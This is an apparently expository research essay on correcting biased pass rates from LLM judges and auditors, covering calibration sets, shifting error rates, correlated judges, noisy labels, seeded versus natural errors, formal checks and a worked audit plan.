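Labels are expensive and judges are cheap, so researchers often have a judge mark everything and report the share it passes. That share is biased. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised for disease screening in 1978. If the judge passes a share p of steps, misses a share m of the errors and flags a share f of the correct steps, the base rate of correct steps is

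b = (p − m) / (1 − f − m).

The share of steps the judge passes is p = b(1 − f) + (1 − b)m, so the corrected base rate is b = (p − m) / (1 − f − m). In Lee and colleagues' main example, the judge misses 30% of errors (m) and flags 10% of correct items (f). If it passes 87% of steps, the corrected base rate is (0.87 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 95%. The raw figure of 87% is too low because false alarms outnumber misses. With this judge, the raw figure is too low when the true base rate is above 75% and too high when it is below.

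The correction needs the miss rate as an input, so it can't be used to estimate it. Both m and f have to come from a calibration set, a sample of steps that people have labelled and the judge has marked. When most steps are correct, the result depends mainly on f. For example, if the pass rate is 87% and the judge flags 8% of correct steps instead of 10%, the estimated share of wrong steps rises from 5% to 8%.

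Small calibration sets can therefore produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled examples of one class for one of its catalogues, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when 1 − f − m is small, meaning the judge barely distinguishes right from wrong.

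With 100 correct and 100 wrong steps in the calibration set, the corrected 95% in the example has a margin of error of about 9 points, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of steps. Labelling 200 random steps without using the judge would give a margin of 3 points. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's multiple-choice answers, and a calibrated judge would need fewer human labels than direct random review in only 6 of 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate at judging GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many labels as direct review. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

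Lee and colleagues shorten the interval by choosing how many calibration labels to assign to each class. For the judge in the example, their rule would put about 160 of 200 labels on correct steps. That works well for estimating the base rate, but estimating the miss rate requires labels on wrong steps. With only the remaining 40, a miss rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Wrong steps are also hard to collect, because when 95% of steps are correct, reviewers have to read about 2,000 random steps to find 100 errors.

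### When the error rates change with difficulty

The correction allows the base rate to differ between the calibration set and the new steps, but it assumes that the judge's m and f stay the same. This assumption may fail if the new problems are harder, because auditors usually miss more errors on harder problems.

Suppose the judge from the example, calibrated on easy problems, misses 70% of errors on hard ones and still flags 10% of correct steps. If 60% of the steps on hard problems are correct, the judge passes 82% of all steps. Correcting that figure with the judge's rates from the easy problems gives an estimate of 87% correct, which increases the overestimate from 22 points to 27.

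*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) analyses the same danger when researchers calibrate a judge on one version of an agent and apply the correction to the next. The correction divides by 1 − f − m, so it magnifies any change in the judge's behaviour. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the judge's average rates shift by the covariance between its accuracy on each kind of trace and how much more common that kind is in the new data. The rates therefore don't shift if the judge is equally accurate on all kinds of trace, even if that accuracy is low.

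Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 calibration examples for each of two systems, and the corrected difference between the systems could be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points. A larger calibration set would narrow that range, but the result would still depend on the unproven assumption that error rates measured on the set also hold outside it.

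Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting the estimate for each group, and then combining the estimates. The same method could work for easy and hard problems if each group has enough labelled errors.

A different method makes no assumptions about the judge. People label a random sample of the steps the judge has marked, then add the average difference in that sample (label minus verdict) to the judge's overall pass rate. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. If the judge passes 82% of all steps, and its pass rate in the sample is 22 points above the true share of correct steps, the estimate is 60%. This works only if the sample comes from the steps being audited. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased when the labelled set has a different share of correct steps.

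### Estimates with few labels or none

In principle, researchers can estimate a judge's error rates without labels by asking it about each item several times and fitting a latent class model to the answers. They treat each item's true label as unknown and estimate the base rate and error rates that best explain the answers. If the judge passes most items nine or ten times out of ten and others two or three times, the fitted model has two classes of items, with an estimate of how often the judge errs on each.

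The simple version assumes that repeated verdicts on an item are independent once its true label is fixed. Zhang and Martinez (2026) tested this assumption in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* by having seven open-weight models each judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On the half of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The simple version's 95% intervals for the miss rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) excluded the true value in all 42 settings.

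Running a judge several times on the same item shows how inconsistent the judge is, but it can't reveal an error that the judge misses every time. If the judge passes a flawed item ten times out of ten, the results look like strong evidence that the item is correct.

Zhang and Martinez add a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts, and on the balanced data their 95% intervals then contained the true value about 90% of the time. This version almost always needs at least five verdicts per item, and it still assumes that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. When those two rates are close, labeling some items improves the estimated base rate but not the classification of individual items. The experiment included no data with rare errors.

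*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, using a small labelled set and the judge's verdicts on a much larger set. The method uses the labelled examples to set a plausible range for each error rate, then finds the values within those ranges that best fit both the labels and the verdicts. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that also treated the judge as uniformly reliable. A version with separate ranges for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

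These ranges are wide when errors are rare. If 100 labelled steps include five errors and the judge catches three, Shen and colleagues' default method would give a range of 22% to 64% for the judge's miss rate.

### Auditors that miss the same errors

Another way to save labels is to treat the agreement of several auditors as the truth. This works well only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors coincide when they choose the better of two responses. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of judges is

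n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Their main panel used five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. (This number describes how precisely the panel's average vote is known. It doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.)

Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different providers didn't help much, since the correlation between frontier models was about the same across providers as within one.

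Estimates of missed errors can be much too low when auditors tend to miss the same ones. If two auditors each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% of errors escape both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, about 13% do. Researchers who used the second auditor to find what the first had missed, and assumed independence, would overlook about three times as many errors as they expected.

A weaker auditor can therefore be useful as a second reader if it makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's advantage is in finding doubtful cases for people to review, since its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges (91.5% against 93.3%).

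### Wrong reference labels

The calculations so far assume that human labels are correct, but when errors are rare, even a small share of wrong labels can badly distort a measured miss rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 steps are wrong, and annotators mislabel 1% of both the wrong and the correct steps. They label 99 of the 100 wrong steps as errors, but also 99 of the 9,900 correct steps. A perfect auditor would pass those 99 correct steps, so it would appear to miss half of the 198 labelled errors.

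| Steps that are really wrong | Labelled errors in 10,000 steps | Labelled errors that are correct steps | Apparent miss rate of a perfect auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | 99 | 50% |
| 5% | 590 | 95 | 16% |
| 20% | 2,060 | 80 | 4% |

This takes little work to fix, because a second annotator has to re-examine only the steps labelled wrong. Re-examining only the cases where the auditor and the label disagree would favour the auditor, because false labels that match the auditor's verdict would never be corrected.

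Errors that the annotators overlook can make the measured miss rate too low. Suppose there are 100 real errors and the annotators find 80, of which the auditor catches 70. The auditor's measured miss rate is 12.5%. If it catches only 5 of the 20 harder errors that the annotators overlooked, its true miss rate is 25%. Re-examining the labelled errors can't uncover the overlooked ones, so some of the steps labelled correct also need a second reading.

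Disagreement between labellers shows roughly how large these problems are. Yeadon and colleagues had their physics traces labelled twice, once by physicists and once through a debate between two language models. On the traces that both covered, the two sets of labels agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 79.3% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. If each set marked errors in about 45% of traces, the share in the final labels, they would agree on the reasoning about half the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.58. When both identified a first wrong step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance.

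Human annotators disagreed in much the same way. In a pilot with six annotators and 18 traces, pairs agreed on whether there was an error 85.9% of the time, on the exact step 43.4% of the time, and on the step to within one position 64.3% of the time. They disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning, which suggests a clearer labelling rule would help.

Some of the auditors' apparent failures to locate errors may therefore reflect uncertain labels. On the 19 traces where both sets of labels and the final decision marked the same step, auditors without the answer located the error 38% of the time, compared with 26% overall. Those errors may also have been more obvious, so better labels may not explain the whole difference.

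Supposedly clean items need checking too. In two studies of scientific results and data, Dong read every flag on the clean items and found that the auditor had flagged real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. Counting these flags as false alarms would have overstated the auditor's false-alarm rate.

### Natural and seeded errors

When natural errors are rare, researchers can insert their own. With 100 seeded errors in known places, a miss rate of 30% has a margin of error of 9 percentage points, and researchers don't have to search thousands of correct steps for errors. But this method measures only the miss rate on seeded errors, which may not resemble the mistakes models actually make. Yeadon and colleagues used only natural errors for this reason.

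Seeded errors can be too easy to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a benchmark made by inserting an error into one step of an AI agent's log. They trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without seeing the task or any other step. It picked out the faulty step in all 311 logs of one agent and 95% of the logs of another. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole log, found it in 59% of the first agent's logs. Many of these errors contradicted something earlier in the log, but the classifier can't have found them by noticing the contradiction, because it saw only one step at a time.

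The way the errors were seeded left a second clue to their location, because the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 logs. Models fine-tuned on this benchmark scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without such training lost at most 9 points. A seeded benchmark may therefore still be useful for testing an auditor that has never trained on seeded errors, though these errors could be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

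Another benchmark in the same study contains both kinds of error.

| Method | Injected errors located | Natural errors located | All errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading one step's words | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The two methods tie only because about two-thirds of the errors are injected. Part of the contrast between injected and natural errors may come from the subject matter, since every coding failure was injected and most failures in agents' tasks were natural. In a separate test on agents' tasks alone, using a step's words worked better than using its position, length and format for locating injected errors, but not for locating natural ones.

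Seeding can be improved. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had models introduce some of the flaws in their solutions, and experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote them. Developers could also have the model that inserts the errors reword some correct steps, so that a change of style no longer gives the error away, and use Xu and Gao's single-step classifier to check whether this worked. I would still use seeded errors mainly to compare auditors or to notice when one gets worse, and estimate the actual miss rate from natural errors.

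### Formal checks as a reference

A program can settle some questions about a step without human labels. In *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates each trace into a small formal language that records what each step uses and computes. A program then checks whether each step relies only on earlier results, the calculations are right, the trace respects any constraints the program can evaluate, and the conclusion meets the stated goal. A language model judges claims that depend on common sense or the meaning of ordinary language, so those verdicts are as uncertain as any other model's.

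The translation is another weak point. A model that reads a flawed trace while translating the problem might leave out the constraint that the trace violates, so Zhong and colleagues have one model extract the facts and constraints from the problem before a second translates the trace. Even so, a program can approve a calculation that doesn't match the problem. If a solution to the school example said that 6 boxes of pens hold 6 × 12 = 72 pens, the program would accept the arithmetic, although each box holds 20.

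Dong measured this limit on scientific reports. A program that traced every reported number to its source flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their own files, but none of the 25 in which the report, the results file and the log all contained the same false result. A language-model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, and 21 of its objections identified the fault.

Formal checks can provide thousands of reliable labels for one kind of error, such as arithmetic slips, and show how many of those errors an auditor misses. The auditor may miss other kinds of errors at a different rate. In the iGSM and cryptarithm experiments, almost none of the errors were arithmetic.

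### A worked audit plan

Suppose a team has 1,000 problems with one ten-step trace each, and an auditor has flagged 300 of the 10,000 steps. Before looking at any results, the team sets the auditor's threshold, the division into steps and the labelling rule. Under this rule, the team labels a valid step correct even if it builds on an earlier error, so that one overlooked error counts as one miss.

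The team then runs an arithmetic checker and a second, quite different auditor on the passed steps. The 700 passed steps that either of them flags form a doubtful group. People review every step the first auditor flagged and random samples from both the doubtful group and the remaining passed steps, with these results.

| Steps | Number | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
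| Flagged | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Passed, doubtful | 700 | 200 | 12 | 42 |
| Passed, confident | 9,000 | 600 | 2 | 30 |

By this estimate, the auditor missed 72 of 222 errors, a miss rate of 32%. It also raised false alarms on about 1.5% of correct steps. Its accuracy is 97.8%, the same as if it had passed every step, because it raised one false alarm for every error it caught.

The reviewers see the 1,100 steps in random order without the auditor's verdicts. A second reviewer checks every step the first marked wrong, mixed with an equal number the first marked correct so that the first verdict isn't obvious. To test the reviewers, the team also adds 40 errors to traces that don't count towards the results. If the reviewers find 36 of them, they probably overlook at least a tenth of natural errors too. These oversights wouldn't change the estimated miss rate if reviewers overlooked the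 same share of the errors the auditor flagged and the errors it passed, but they are likely to overlook more of those it passed, which tend to be harder to spot.

Combining exact 95% intervals for the two groups of passed steps gives roughly 39 to 156 misses, or a miss rate between 21% and 51%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the confident group, where the sample contained only two errors. The sample averages about one step per problem, so correlation between steps from the same problem should widen the range only slightly. If the team reviewed another 600 confident steps and found errors at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 22% to 46%. At 16 minutes per step, this review would take 160 hours.
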